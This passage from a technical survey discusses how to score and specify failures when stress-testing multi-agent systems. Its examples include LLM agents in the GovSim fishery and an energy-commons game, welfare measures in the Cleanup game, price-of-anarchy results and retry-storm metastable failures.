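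Measuring the stock at the start of each month, after the fish have doubled, makes things worse. A lake that loses 50 tons a month always holds 100 tons at that point, and so does a lake that loses 10. Every safe catch would then score 95, and the score would be flat on both sides of the collapse threshold.

The cliff comes partly from the assumption that the agents keep demanding the same tonnage as the lake empties. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator in which an agent's catch is its effort multiplied by a fishing efficiency and the current stock, so catches shrink as the stock does. If GovSim's agents likewise take a fixed share of the stock each month, the score falls much more smoothly. It is again 45 when they take half the stock, about 34 at 51%, and about 9 at 55%. At 60% the lake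 drops just below the floor in month eleven, and the score is −0.7. Language-model agents name a tonnage, so they could either hold it steady or lower it as the stock falls, and a tester should look at some traces before deciding how misleading the floor score will be.

### Scores that give the search a direction

Other measurements of the same runs can give a search more information. The table shows three of them alongside the floor score, for a constant monthly catch. Months survived includes the month of collapse, and the sustainable yield is half the stock at the start of the month.

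| Total catch (tons) | Floor score | Months survived | First catch ÷ sustainable yield | Change in stock by month two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 12 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 51 | −5 | 6 | 1.02 | −2 |
| 52 | −5 | 5 | 1.04 | −4 |
| 60 | −5 | 3 | 1.20 | −20 |

Survival time, one of GovSim's own metrics, is a margin in time, much like time robustness. It distinguishes between runs that collapse early and late, but not between runs that survive, which all get the maximum of 12. Running the simulator past the deadline may help, because a lake that collapses in month 15 was presumably closer to collapse than one that never does. GovSim also reports a survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months, which describes a batch of runs rather than a single trace. With five runs it can take only six values, so it would change in steps during a search.

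The ratio of catch to sustainable yield is the most useful guide in the table because it changes smoothly through the cliff. If the tester takes the worst month, as the standard rule for "always" does, the plateau returns, because emptying a lake always means catching exactly twice its sustainable yield. Averaging the ratio over the months survived still separates the three collapses, at 1.30, 1.35 and 1.57.

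A high ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself mean the run has failed. If agents take 60 tons one month and 30 the next, the lake is full again by month three. It therefore makes sense to use the ratio to guide the search and the floor to decide whether a run counts as a counterexample.

An observer can measure the trend of the stock without knowing the sustainable yield, which helps when nobody knows how fast a resource regenerates. At a catch of 51 tons, the stock falls by 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 tons in successive months, so an observer could see the acceleration by month four. But the trend is zero for every safe catch, because the lake can't grow past 100 tons. A falling stock may also settle at a lower level, since a lake with 60 tons can supply 30 tons a month indefinitely.

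GovSim's over-usage metric sounds like the ratio, but it is the share of individual catches that exceed the whole group's sustainability threshold. If five agents take 12 tons each per month, the fish stock collapses in month three, yet over-usage is zero because no agent's catch exceeds the monthly thresholds of 50, 40 and 20 tons. Over-usage can also be higher in a community that lasts longer. In the 2024 results, Llama-3-8B emptied every resource in the first month with an over-usage of 20%, while Qwen-110B lasted 4.5 months on average with 47%. A falsifier that maximized over-usage would have selected the longer-lived community.

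Two later variants changed the definition. Borah compares each catch with an equal share of the sustainable amount, so five agents taking 12 tons each from a full lake would all count as over-users. Rehm found that, with newer models, never more than 1.08% of catches counted as over-use under GovSim's definition, and replaced it with "overshoot", the share of rounds in which the total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity. Five agents taking 12 tons each would also exceed this limit. But because the limit depends on the lake's capacity rather than its current stock, overshoot can miss overfishing in a depleted lake. If a lake with a capacity of 100 tons is down to 40, a catch of 30 doesn't count as overshoot, although the lake can replace only 20.

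Harvest efficiency would be an even worse target, because it falls both when agents deplete the lake and when they fish too little. GovSim defines it as the total catch divided by the lake's maximum sustainable yield, 12 × 50 = 600 tons, capped at 100%. A community that takes 24 tons a month for a year scores 48.0%. One that takes 51 tons a month until the lake collapses in month six scores 48.8%, assuming it catches the last 38 tons. In Borah's results, a search for low efficiency would have picked GPT-4o with a boss, which had an efficiency of 0.743 and survived every run, over o4-mini with equal agents, which had 0.750 and survived two runs in five.

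Borah also measures the share of the remaining pool that the boss or king takes each round. Across the eleven models, a higher share went with earlier collapse (correlation −0.86). But in two of the games with GPT-5, the pool always survived under a boss who took 37.3% on average and never survived under a king who took 37.5%. A measure that predicts collapse across models can therefore fail to distinguish the conditions a falsifier would be choosing between.

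Piatti and colleagues report several metrics because, they argue, no single number can track the whole state of such a game. A falsifier, however, usually needs one number. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five GovSim metrics into a weighted score that emphasizes survival time, survival rate and low over-usage. The score makes conditions easy to compare, but one metric can mask another. With models like Rehm's, the over-usage component would hardly change.

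### When the lake survives and the community does not

GovSim's agents never need to eat, so its collapse rule depends only on the fish stock. Gupta and colleagues make each agent consume a fixed amount each round and remove any agent whose savings drop below zero. They measure survival time until the stock falls to a set minimum or the first agent starves, whichever happens sooner.

The two conditions can conflict, because catching fewer fish helps the lake but may starve the fishers. Rehm's simulator, GovSim-SelfGovern, has five agents and the same lake with a doubling fish stock, but each agent needs 7 tons a round and drops out permanently if its catch and savings fall short. Savings start at zero. If every agent took 6 tons in the first round, 70 tons would remain in the lake, for a floor score of 65, but all five agents would starve.

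In Rehm's experiments, groups of Mistral Large 3 agents with plentiful fish and no self-made laws completed all 12 rounds in every run and never overshot the sustainable catch. These runs would meet any requirement on the stock, yet on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still active at the end. In the same condition, all five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents were still active when the lake collapsed, after 2.6 rounds on average. A falsifier that checked only the stock would report the Haiku runs but miss the loss of agents in the Mistral runs.

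One repair is to add "and always (active agents = 5)", but the number of active agents changes in jumps, like the car's gears, so it doesn't show how close the first loss is. A smoother measure is the smallest value, over all agents, of catch plus savings minus 7, which falls as the poorest agent gets closer to starving. This margin and the stock's are both in tons, but their typical sizes are very different, so joining them with "and" would cause masking.

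GovSim-SelfGovern complicates the specification further because its agents can expel one another. They propose laws as short Python programs, a sandbox tests each proposal, and a majority vote enacts it. A law can cap catches, move savings between agents or remove a member. Rehm's main outcome, "intact-community survival", requires that the run reach round 12 and that no agent starve. An expelled agent doesn't count as starved, so a community can pass this test by expelling members before they starve.

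This matters most in the harshest condition, where the lake's capacity shrinks until it can supply 28 tons a round, exactly enough for four agents but 7 tons short of what five need. Rehm tried two changes that each raised intact-community survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs out of 40. One was to let the agents reason at length, and all 11 of those communities survived by reducing their membership. The other was to start the community with a treasury of 100 units, and ten of those 11 kept all five members. Whether a specification should treat these outcomes as equal is a question about values, and anyone who counts expulsion as a failure has to write that into the requirement.

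Self-government itself raised intact-community survival from 52.5% to 75.0% when fish were plentiful. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm ran.

Rehm's voting experiments also suggest disturbances unrelated to fish. Agents approved a law removing a member 8.3% of the time when the removal was immediate and the ballot named the member. They approved it 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot didn't show it. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so they had noticed it. A falsifier that varied only stocks and catches would not test the wording of ballots, which could decide who survives in a community this close to the limit.

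### A reserve that drains slowly

The lake in the constant-catch example dies within months. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, studied a slower decline. Four agents manage household electricity and share an energy reserve. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, so each is 2.75 kWh short and the group is 11 kWh short. They can draw on the reserve, cut some of their demand, or leave the shortfall to the utility grid. They cannot communicate. They are instructed to keep their own service running and warned in the prompt that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone.

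The reserve holds 60 kWh and refills fastest when it is half full, at 30 kWh. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand at 11 and set the refill rate so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the fastest possible refill. They ran each model ten times at each setting in this fixed grid and scored each run by its average reserve gap over 24 rounds. If a round ends with the reserve below 30 kWh, the gap is the shortfall as a fraction of 30 kWh. Otherwise, the gap is zero. A round that ends at 15 kWh, for example, has a gap of 0.5.

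| Demand ÷ fastest refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

No single withdrawal in these runs looks like a failure, because an agent that is short of electricity is drawing on a reserve that exists for that purpose. But at the 1.2 setting, the group's requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the reserve's fastest refill rate, and the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The populations that drained it then had to buy electricity from the grid.

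A search would detect a problem much earlier with the reserve gap than with a requirement that the reserve never run out. At the 1.2 setting, the average reserve fell below its best level between rounds 5 and 7, but the reserve in a typical run didn't run out until between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model. Test length also matters, because between 93% and 99% of the grid purchases came in the second half of the run. A 12-round test, the length GovSim uses, would have missed nearly all of them.

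The gap is a poor search score for safe runs because it is zero whenever the reserve stays above its best level. It is therefore zero at both the 0.8 setting and the 1.0 setting, although the 1.0 setting has no slack left. Keeping the sign, so that a reserve of 45 kWh counts as 0.5 above its best level, would restore the difference if the tester totals positive and negative rounds separately, as Akazaki and Hasuo do. Heavy use also wears out the reserve, lowering its capacity by about 7 of the 60 kWh in the worst cases, and the best level falls with it. A damaged reserve can therefore show a smaller gap than an undamaged one with the same charge, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report capacity loss separately.

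They also checked whether the agents could have avoided the depletion. A computed planner that chose one policy for all four agents to maximize the group's service kept the gap at zero in every setting. This result depends on how much weight the planner gives to later service, but it shows that scarcity alone did not force the reserve to run down. At the 1.2 setting, more reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but left the other two models' gaps about the same.

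A falsifier would need a check like this for every counterexample it returned. If it can lower the refill rate or shrink the lake without limit, it can produce shortages that no group could survive intact, such as Rehm's harshest condition without savings. Rerunning each counterexample with a planner in charge would separate these shortages from the failures that the agents could have avoided.

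## The Cleanup game: choosing a measure of group welfare

In the Cleanup game, agents usually fail by doing too little, unlike in the fishery, where they fail by taking too much. Agents on a grid collect apples from an orchard for one point each. The apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a nearby river. Any agent can clean the river, but it has to leave the orchard and earns nothing while it cleans. Each agent is better off if others do the cleaning, but if none of them cleans, nobody gets any apples.

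Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, introduced the game with five agents and a river that starts too dirty for apples to grow. They gave some groups a built-in dislike of earning more than others, and in these groups two of the five agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. These groups earned a lot in total, but whether that counts as success depends on how much weight the two cleaners get. Cleanup has no collapse rule like the fishery's 5-ton floor, so the tester has to turn each run's list of payoffs, one per agent, into a single number.

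### Four measures of the same payoffs

The table applies four common measures to two hypothetical outcomes. In the first, four agents harvest and one cleans full time. In the second, all five share the cleaning and lose some output by walking back and forth.

| Measure | Payoffs 20, 20, 20, 20, 0 | Payoffs 14, 14, 14, 14, 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 80 | 70 |
| Worst-off agent's payoff | 0 | 14 |
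| Gini coefficient | 0.2 | 0 |
| Product of payoffs | 0 | 537,824 |

A falsifier that minimizes total output would pick the second outcome as the worse failure, while one that minimizes the worst-off agent's payoff would pick the first. Economists use the term "maximin" for the opposite goal of maximizing that payoff.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, divided by 2 × the number of agents × total output. In the first outcome, four pairs have a gap of 20, so the coefficient is 160 / (2 × 5 × 80) = 0.2. Hughes and colleagues report "equality", which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

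Inequality is a poor failure score on its own, because five agents who all starve are perfectly equal. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports that the Gini coefficient in another shared-resource game was lowest after welfare had collapsed. A falsifier that maximized inequality would steer away from total collapse.

The formula also fails when payoffs can be negative. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) used a version of Cleanup with ten agents in which every use of the cleaning beam costs a point. Suppose four agents end with 3 points and a fifth with −10. The total is only 2, so the Gini coefficient is 5.2, well outside its normal range of 0 to 1. If four agents end with −1 and the fifth with −10, the total is negative and the coefficient is −0.51, which would rank this outcome as more equal than perfect equality. Equality scores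 in Gallego's experiments went as low as −15.9. A search for low equality would favor runs whose total is just above zero, because the formula divides by that total.

The product of payoffs, which economists call Nash welfare, halves when any one agent's payoff halves, however much the others earn. But it drops to zero as soon as one agent earns nothing, so it can't distinguish one such agent from five. It also doesn't work with negative payoffs, since two losses multiply to a positive number.

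Gallego points out that a group can get the same low total output from too little cleaning, which leaves few apples, or too much, which wastes points and labor. The two problems need opposite corrections, and total output alone doesn't show which one is needed. Other measures can. With too little cleaning, agents collect their apples early and then run out, while with too much, the cleaners bear the losses and equality falls. Gallego had a language model write a program to control the agents and revise it based on the results. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the final programs earned 1.79 points per time step when the model received only the average reward, and 2.75 when it also received the other measures. A falsifier that uses a language model to propose disturbances might benefit from the same extra information.

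### One search, two objectives

In a May 2026 follow-up, the choice of measure changed what an automated search found. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 as a researcher to edit the prompt, feedback, helper functions and settings for a second model, which wrote the program that controlled all ten agents. Opus kept an edit if it raised the welfare score and undid it otherwise. The score was either efficiency (total points per time step) or the worst-off agent's payoff. Opus's instructions were otherwise the same under both scores and did not mention taking turns.

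There were eight Cleanup runs, two for each combination of score and program-writing model. The table gives averages, with the unedited starting setup for comparison.

| Program writer | Search maximized | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | starting setup | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | worst-off payoff | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
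| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | starting setup | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | worst-off payoff | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

The efficiency searches found fixed roles, and none of the four runs included a mechanism for sharing the burden of cleaning. In the best run, the program sent more agents to clean when the river was dirtier, but it always chose the lowest-numbered ones. Three of the four maximin runs used rotation. In the best of these, three of the ten agents cleaned at any time, and the roles shifted every 50 steps. In the fourth maximin run, all the agents switched between cleaning and harvesting together, depending on the level of waste.

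With both models, maximizing efficiency left the worst-off agent poorer than in the starting setup. With Gemini, a requirement on total output would hardly distinguish the two kinds of program, although the worst-off agent's payoff differs by 501 points between them.

The measure matters less when the burden falls evenly on the agents. In a second game, Gathering, agents only collect apples and have no river to clean, and searches for efficiency alone produced equality scores of at least 0.94. The best measure to search on may also differ from the one the tester cares about. With a much smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, searching on the worst-off agent's payoff produced an efficiency of 1.71, while searching on efficiency produced only 0.87, though each search was run only once.

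Gallego searched for good outcomes and left adversarial objectives to future work. The measure would probably also guide a search for bad outcomes, but results from maximizing it don't carry over to minimizing it. A search that raises the lowest payoff has to help whichever agent is worst off at the moment, and so eventually all of them, while a search that lowers it only has to harm one agent badly. In a version where agents lose points for cleaning, it may not even need to do that, since a prosperous group with one full-time cleaner already has a very low minimum. By contrast, a search can raise total output while hurting a few agents, but has to hurt most of them to make it very low.

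Gallego's search also changed the agents' program while keeping the game fixed, whereas a falsifier tests fixed agents under different conditions. Because one program controlled all ten agents, none of them could defect from the rotation, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-interested agents would keep to it. That is one of the things we would want a falsifier to test.

### Low welfare that nobody could avoid

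As in the fishery, a falsifier can create shortages that no group could avoid. Here it only has to stop the apples from growing.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues ran into this problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), when they trained agents to navigate mazes built by an adversary. An adversary that only tried to lower the agent's reward had an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. The problem also arises when the adversary controls a teammate. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes an adversarial teammate that kept the score down by standing still in a corner.

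The repair is to score the shortfall from attainable welfare:

shortfall = attainable welfare − actual welfare

Both terms refer to the same disturbance, so an impossible situation has a shortfall of zero. Dennis and colleagues call the shortfall "regret". Here are three disturbances with invented numbers.

| Disturbance | Actual welfare | Attainable welfare | Shortfall | Actual ÷ attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
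| Apples stop growing | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Waste builds up twice as fast | 30 | 90 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Most of the orchard disappears | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |

A search on raw welfare would choose the first row, a search on the shortfall the second, and a search on the ratio the third. The shortfall favors disturbances where the group has a lot of welfare to lose, while the ratio can give a high rank to a failure that reduces welfare very little.

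Either version still needs a welfare measure. In Gallego's undisturbed game, the efficiency-seeking programs that Gemini wrote have no known shortfall in total output, but the worst-off agent's payoff is at least 501 points lower than it could be.

### The price of anarchy

Economists use a ratio of this kind to measure how much welfare a group loses to self-interest. They compare the best possible welfare with welfare at an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior. The price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium, while the price of stability uses the best one. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes the price of stability as capturing the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator selects the equilibrium.

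Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, searched for bad equilibria in a simulated market. In this market, 110 language models bid for the right to answer each prompt, and the highest bidder pays its bid. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its costs. Welfare is the winner's value, so the best possible welfare is easy to calculate by assigning each prompt to the model that values it most. The market falls short when that model bids too low to increase its profit and loses to a model that values the prompt less. In theory, an equilibrium can lose up to about 37% of the best possible welfare.

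To look for bad cases, Trivedi and colleagues had each simulated bidder repeatedly choose the bid that most reduced welfare, among bids that earned at least 95% of its best possible profit. Without that limit, the search could have destroyed welfare by having the strongest models bid nothing. The search found an approximate equilibrium with 98.8% of the best possible welfare, compared with 99.2% for a typical one. Smaller markets did worse if they lacked competition. With one strong general-purpose model facing three weaker specialists, the welfare loss was 5.1%, and replacing one specialist with a second generalist reduced it to 0.8%.

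Ratios also depend on where zero cost is set. If a group's cost is 12 but could have been 10, the ratio is 1.2, but adding an unavoidable 100 to both lowers it to about 1.02. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) instead measures how far each agent's cost lies below the level at which it would leave the system. If that level is 15 in this example, the group saves 3 but could have saved 5, for a ratio of 1.67. Adding 100 to all three numbers leaves this ratio unchanged.

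### Estimating what was attainable

The best possible welfare in the auction follows from the models' values, but in a game like Cleanup nobody knows it exactly, and it changes with every disturbance. Dennis and colleagues estimate the best possible result in their mazes by training a second agent in the same mazes and comparing rewards. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) uses the best result so far in the same environment as the estimate.

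Such estimates can be too low. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the second agent also fails in a hard but feasible case, the estimated regret is zero and the search learns nothing from that case. Estimates can also be too high by chance. Dennis and colleagues subtract the first agent's average reward from the second agent's best, so two equally good agents with variable results would still show some regret. If a tester compares averages over enough runs, a positive shortfall is good evidence that a better outcome was possible, but a shortfall of zero may only mean that the comparison group was no better.

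Finding the optimum separately for each disturbance would avoid much of this, but it would be slow. Gallego's searches on Cleanup took between 3.7 and 13.2 hours each. Even at 3.7 hours, estimating attainable welfare for 100 disturbances would take more than two weeks if the searches ran one after another. A falsifier could use a faster estimate during the search and run the slower one only on the counterexamples it returns.

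Another option is to compare two real systems, as in differential adaptive stress testing. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), an adversary looked for conditions in which a central planner would lose more welfare than a rival system called the meta-market. It came closest with a supply crunch, but the planner still lost less on average (0.237, compared with 0.318 for the meta-market). The search had only 18 steps and five random seeds, so its failure to find such conditions is weak evidence that none exist.

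Attainable welfare also depends on what the agents can see. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that randomness or limited information can make some regret unavoidable. The programs in Gallego's experiments could read the full game state. If the agents under test see only their surroundings, part of their shortfall against such a program comes from missing information and would remain even if they cooperated perfectly.

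### Welfare in groups of up to 256 agents

Attainable welfare is easier to calculate in simpler games. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, chose three in which each agent either cooperates or defects in each of 20 rounds. They report welfare efficiency, which rescales the group's total payoff so that 0 is the lowest possible total and 1 the highest:

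(actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in words and then translated them into code. Half the prompts were for strategies that put the group first, and half were for selfish ones. Because the strategies run without calls to a language model, Willis and colleagues could test groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. They swept through the possible mixtures of collective and selfish strategies rather than using an optimizer to search for the worst one.

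They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows average welfare efficiency near the end of 2,000 rounds of copying.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributions double and everyone shares them | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk: everyone benefits if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool: agents harvest a shared stock | 91% | 15% |

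Selfish strategies took over in the larger groups. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some happen to contain only cooperators, who then earn enough that others copy them.

Rescaling makes the first row much easier to interpret. In the public goods game, each agent gets 1 point per round if nobody contributes and 2 if everyone does. A welfare efficiency of 4% therefore means about 1.04 points per agent, so the group gained almost nothing from cooperation. Without rescaling, the same result would be 52% of the maximum, and a tester could conclude that the group was performing at about half its potential.

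The collective risk game shows that even a well-scaled measure can mislead a search. Each agent keeps 1 point if it doesn't contribute, and everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. For 64 agents, these rules give the following totals per round.

| Contributors | Total payoff | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 75% |
| 32 | 160 | 100% |
| 31 | 33 | 0% |
| 0 | 64 | 24% |

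As contributors drop out, welfare rises until exactly half are left, and then losing one more takes it from its maximum to its minimum. A falsifier that started from full cooperation and looked for lower welfare at each step would move away from the failure, as in the small system that Eddeland and colleagues built to make graded scores misleading. The number of contributors minus 32 would be a better guide. The 23% result is slightly below the 24% in the table for a group in which nobody contributes.

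The maximum is a demanding standard here. The agents can't communicate and know only how many cooperated in the previous round, so they have no way to agree on which 32 of the 64 should contribute. The result achieved by the best available strategies under the same restrictions would be a fairer estimate of what these agents could have attained.

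## Retry storms: specifying a loop that outlasts its cause

In a metastable failure, a temporary cause pushes the system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions keep it there after the cause is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes that state as a permanent overload with very low goodput, the rate at which the system completes useful work. The paper calls the temporary cause the "trigger" and the feedback loop that outlasts it the "sustaining effect".

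The best-known kind is the retry storm. In an example from Huang and colleagues, clients send 700 requests a second to a service that can handle 1,000. Interference from other programs then cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles.

| Stage | Load (requests/s) | Capacity (requests/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 700 | 1,000 |
| Interference starts | 700 | 600 |
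| Clients retry | 1,400 | 600 |
| Interference ends | 1,400 | 1,000 |

In the last row the trigger is gone, but the load still exceeds capacity. The service spends much of its time on requests whose clients have stopped waiting, so new requests time out too and produce more retries. Retrying is a sensible response to a lost message, but as with the two booksellers, the programs' reactions to one another cause the problem.

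Two results from Huang and colleagues narrow down where a falsifier should search. A trigger can start a metastable failure only if it overloads the service, which here means using up the spare capacity of 300 requests a second. A service always recovers if its normal load is below a safe limit, which is its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the work. If each client retries at most once, that factor is two and the safe limit is 500 requests a second. With two retries the limit is 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. Operators often run above the safe limit because leaving half the machines idle is expensive.

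Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. One more, which they studied from inside Twitter, brought the total to 22 at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 public failures. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade were metastable. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. The reports often lacked detail, so the classification involved some judgment.

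The Twitter failure followed a different loop. Long queues filled the memory, and the program spent more time clearing it, which slowed its work and made the queues longer. A requirement limiting only retries would have missed this failure, whereas one on goodput would cover both loops.

### Why low throughput is the wrong target

A falsifier set to minimize throughput could cut the service's capacity to zero and leave it there. If it were set to minimize goodput, it could send 5,000 requests a second until the end of the run. Both are ordinary overload, which takes no search to find.

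Ranking runs by throughput can also put them in the wrong order. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) reduces a retry storm to a few queues. The server handles 3 requests per round, and up to 10 can wait. When more than 4 are waiting, the excess times out and produces up to 3 retries. After a burst of 10 requests, the queue settles at 7. The server then handles 3 requests per round and 3 retries replace them, even if clients send nothing new. The stuck server is working at full capacity while an undisturbed copy would be idle, so a search for low throughput would select the idle copy.

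Their definition compares two copies of a system, only one of which has experienced the trigger. Both receive the same input from then on. If their outputs keep differing forever for some input, the trigger has left the system in a metastable state. The definition does not separate harmful differences from harmless ones. In one of their examples, the system just adds one unit to its output each round. A tester therefore needs a measure such as goodput to decide which differences are failures.

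### Building the requirement

The formulas in this subsection are illustrations written for the 700-request example. The simplest requirement is that goodput never falls below 630, or 90% of its normal level. Almost any serious trigger would violate it while the trigger lasted, so the requirement has to apply only afterwards:

always (trigger ends → eventually[0,300] (goodput ≥ 630))

This gives the service 300 seconds to recover, but a service that recovers for one second and then relapses would pass. Adding a second window fixes that:

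always (trigger ends → eventually[0,300] always[0,600] (goodput ≥ 630))

Goodput must now return within five minutes and stay up for ten. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) gives a general formula for this kind of requirement, with limits on how long recovery can take and how long it must last. Its successor, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), scores recovery time and duration as a pair. A score of (1, 1) meets both limits, so it ranks above (−1, 2), where the recovery lasted longer than required but came too late. A falsifier that needs a single number could use the smaller of the two, although that brings back masking.

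The fixed level of 630 works only if demand returns to normal. If clients send 500 requests a second after the trigger, goodput cannot reach 630 even if the service is healthy. A safer test requires 90% of the goodput of an untriggered copy that receives the same new requests. The falsifier must also keep new requests below capacity after the trigger ends, or it will find ordinary overload again.

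### Runs that pass because nothing happened

A requirement of the form "if A then B" is vacuously satisfied when A never happens. The service therefore passes any run in which the trigger never fires or never ends. A falsifier could report a thousand runs without a violation even though none of them tested recovery.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a way to check whether an individual trace passes a requirement vacuously. Its example requires every request to receive an acknowledgement within a time limit. A trace with no requests would still pass with any other condition in place of the acknowledgement. A tester can therefore substitute a condition that is always false, and any trace that still passes does so vacuously.

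Vacuous passes are common. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites a report from hardware verification at IBM that about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first runs, and that this always pointed to a real problem. Hill also took a program that checks evidence files and deleted, one at a time, the 112 statements that let it reject a file. For 75 of those deletions, every test still passed. The equivalent precaution for a falsifier is to feed the monitor a trace known to be stuck and confirm that it reports a violation.

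Restricting the search space can rule out most of the remaining cases. In the 700-request example, every run should contain a trigger that removes more than 300 requests per second of spare capacity. The trigger should stop at least 900 seconds before the run ends, so that both time windows fit. The tester should discard runs that break these rules instead of counting them as passes.

Specification is harder when the end of the trigger depends on the system itself. Huang and colleagues describe a rolling restart, in which each rebooted server has to catch up on missed work while the remaining servers carry extra load. If the system is too slow to catch up, the restart never finishes. The worst runs would then pass any requirement that applies only after the restart. The tester can have the falsifier end the trigger at a set time, or add a separate requirement that the trigger end.

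### Finding vulnerable settings before an outage

Three recent papers look for metastable failures in models of a system. None uses an optimizer to search for triggers, but each offers something a falsifier could use.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines four tools, each more realistic but slower than the last. A queueing model takes seconds to analyze, a simulation takes minutes, an emulation on real cloud machines takes hours, and a stress test of the actual service takes even longer. Sweeping the queueing model over thousands of settings narrows them to the few worth simulating, and the final output is one configuration for engineers to test on the real service.

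In the example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. In simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned to 5 for half an hour. The server did not recover when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it did when the queue could hold 35. The difference is probably due to waiting time. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 means a 15-second wait, three times the clients' timeout, while a full queue of 35 means a 3.5-second wait. The emulation also failed to recover, although retries made up a 20% higher share of requests than in the simulation.

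In a follow-up, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) calculate recovery times directly. They model the server as a Markov chain, a system that moves randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state is defined by the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried. In their main example, 9.5 requests arrive per second at a server that can handle 10, with a 9-second timeout and three retries. After 200 seconds at 20 requests per second, the queue was full, and it had not drained 600 seconds later. The model predicts that expected recovery time rises sharply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. It also predicts a quick recovery if arrivals are cut to 8 per second, which a simulation confirmed.

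Alvaro and colleagues define a system as metastable if it quickly settles into one of several groups of states, such as nearly empty or nearly full, but takes far longer to move between them. They point out that a long recovery time alone does not show metastability, because recovery also takes longer when the queue is larger, and extremely long when arrivals exceed capacity. Their example system is metastable at arrival rates between about 9 and 10.5 per second. Whatever its starting state, the queue empties below that range and fills above it.

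The model also shows why a requirement needs a deadline. A full queue in the model always drains eventually, so "never recovers" is never literally true. But in an example with two servers, the system took about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behavior.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to defining metastable failures by low goodput and high latency, because this describes symptoms without explaining the cause, leads to crude remedies such as turning clients away, and misses failures that do not look like overload. They define the underlying fault as a cycle of components, each of which would settle down on its own but can disturb the next. The fault becomes a failure when events keep happening in an order that sustains the disturbances. In a retry storm, for example, the server could fix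 the problem without turning clients away by handling new requests before retries until it has caught up.

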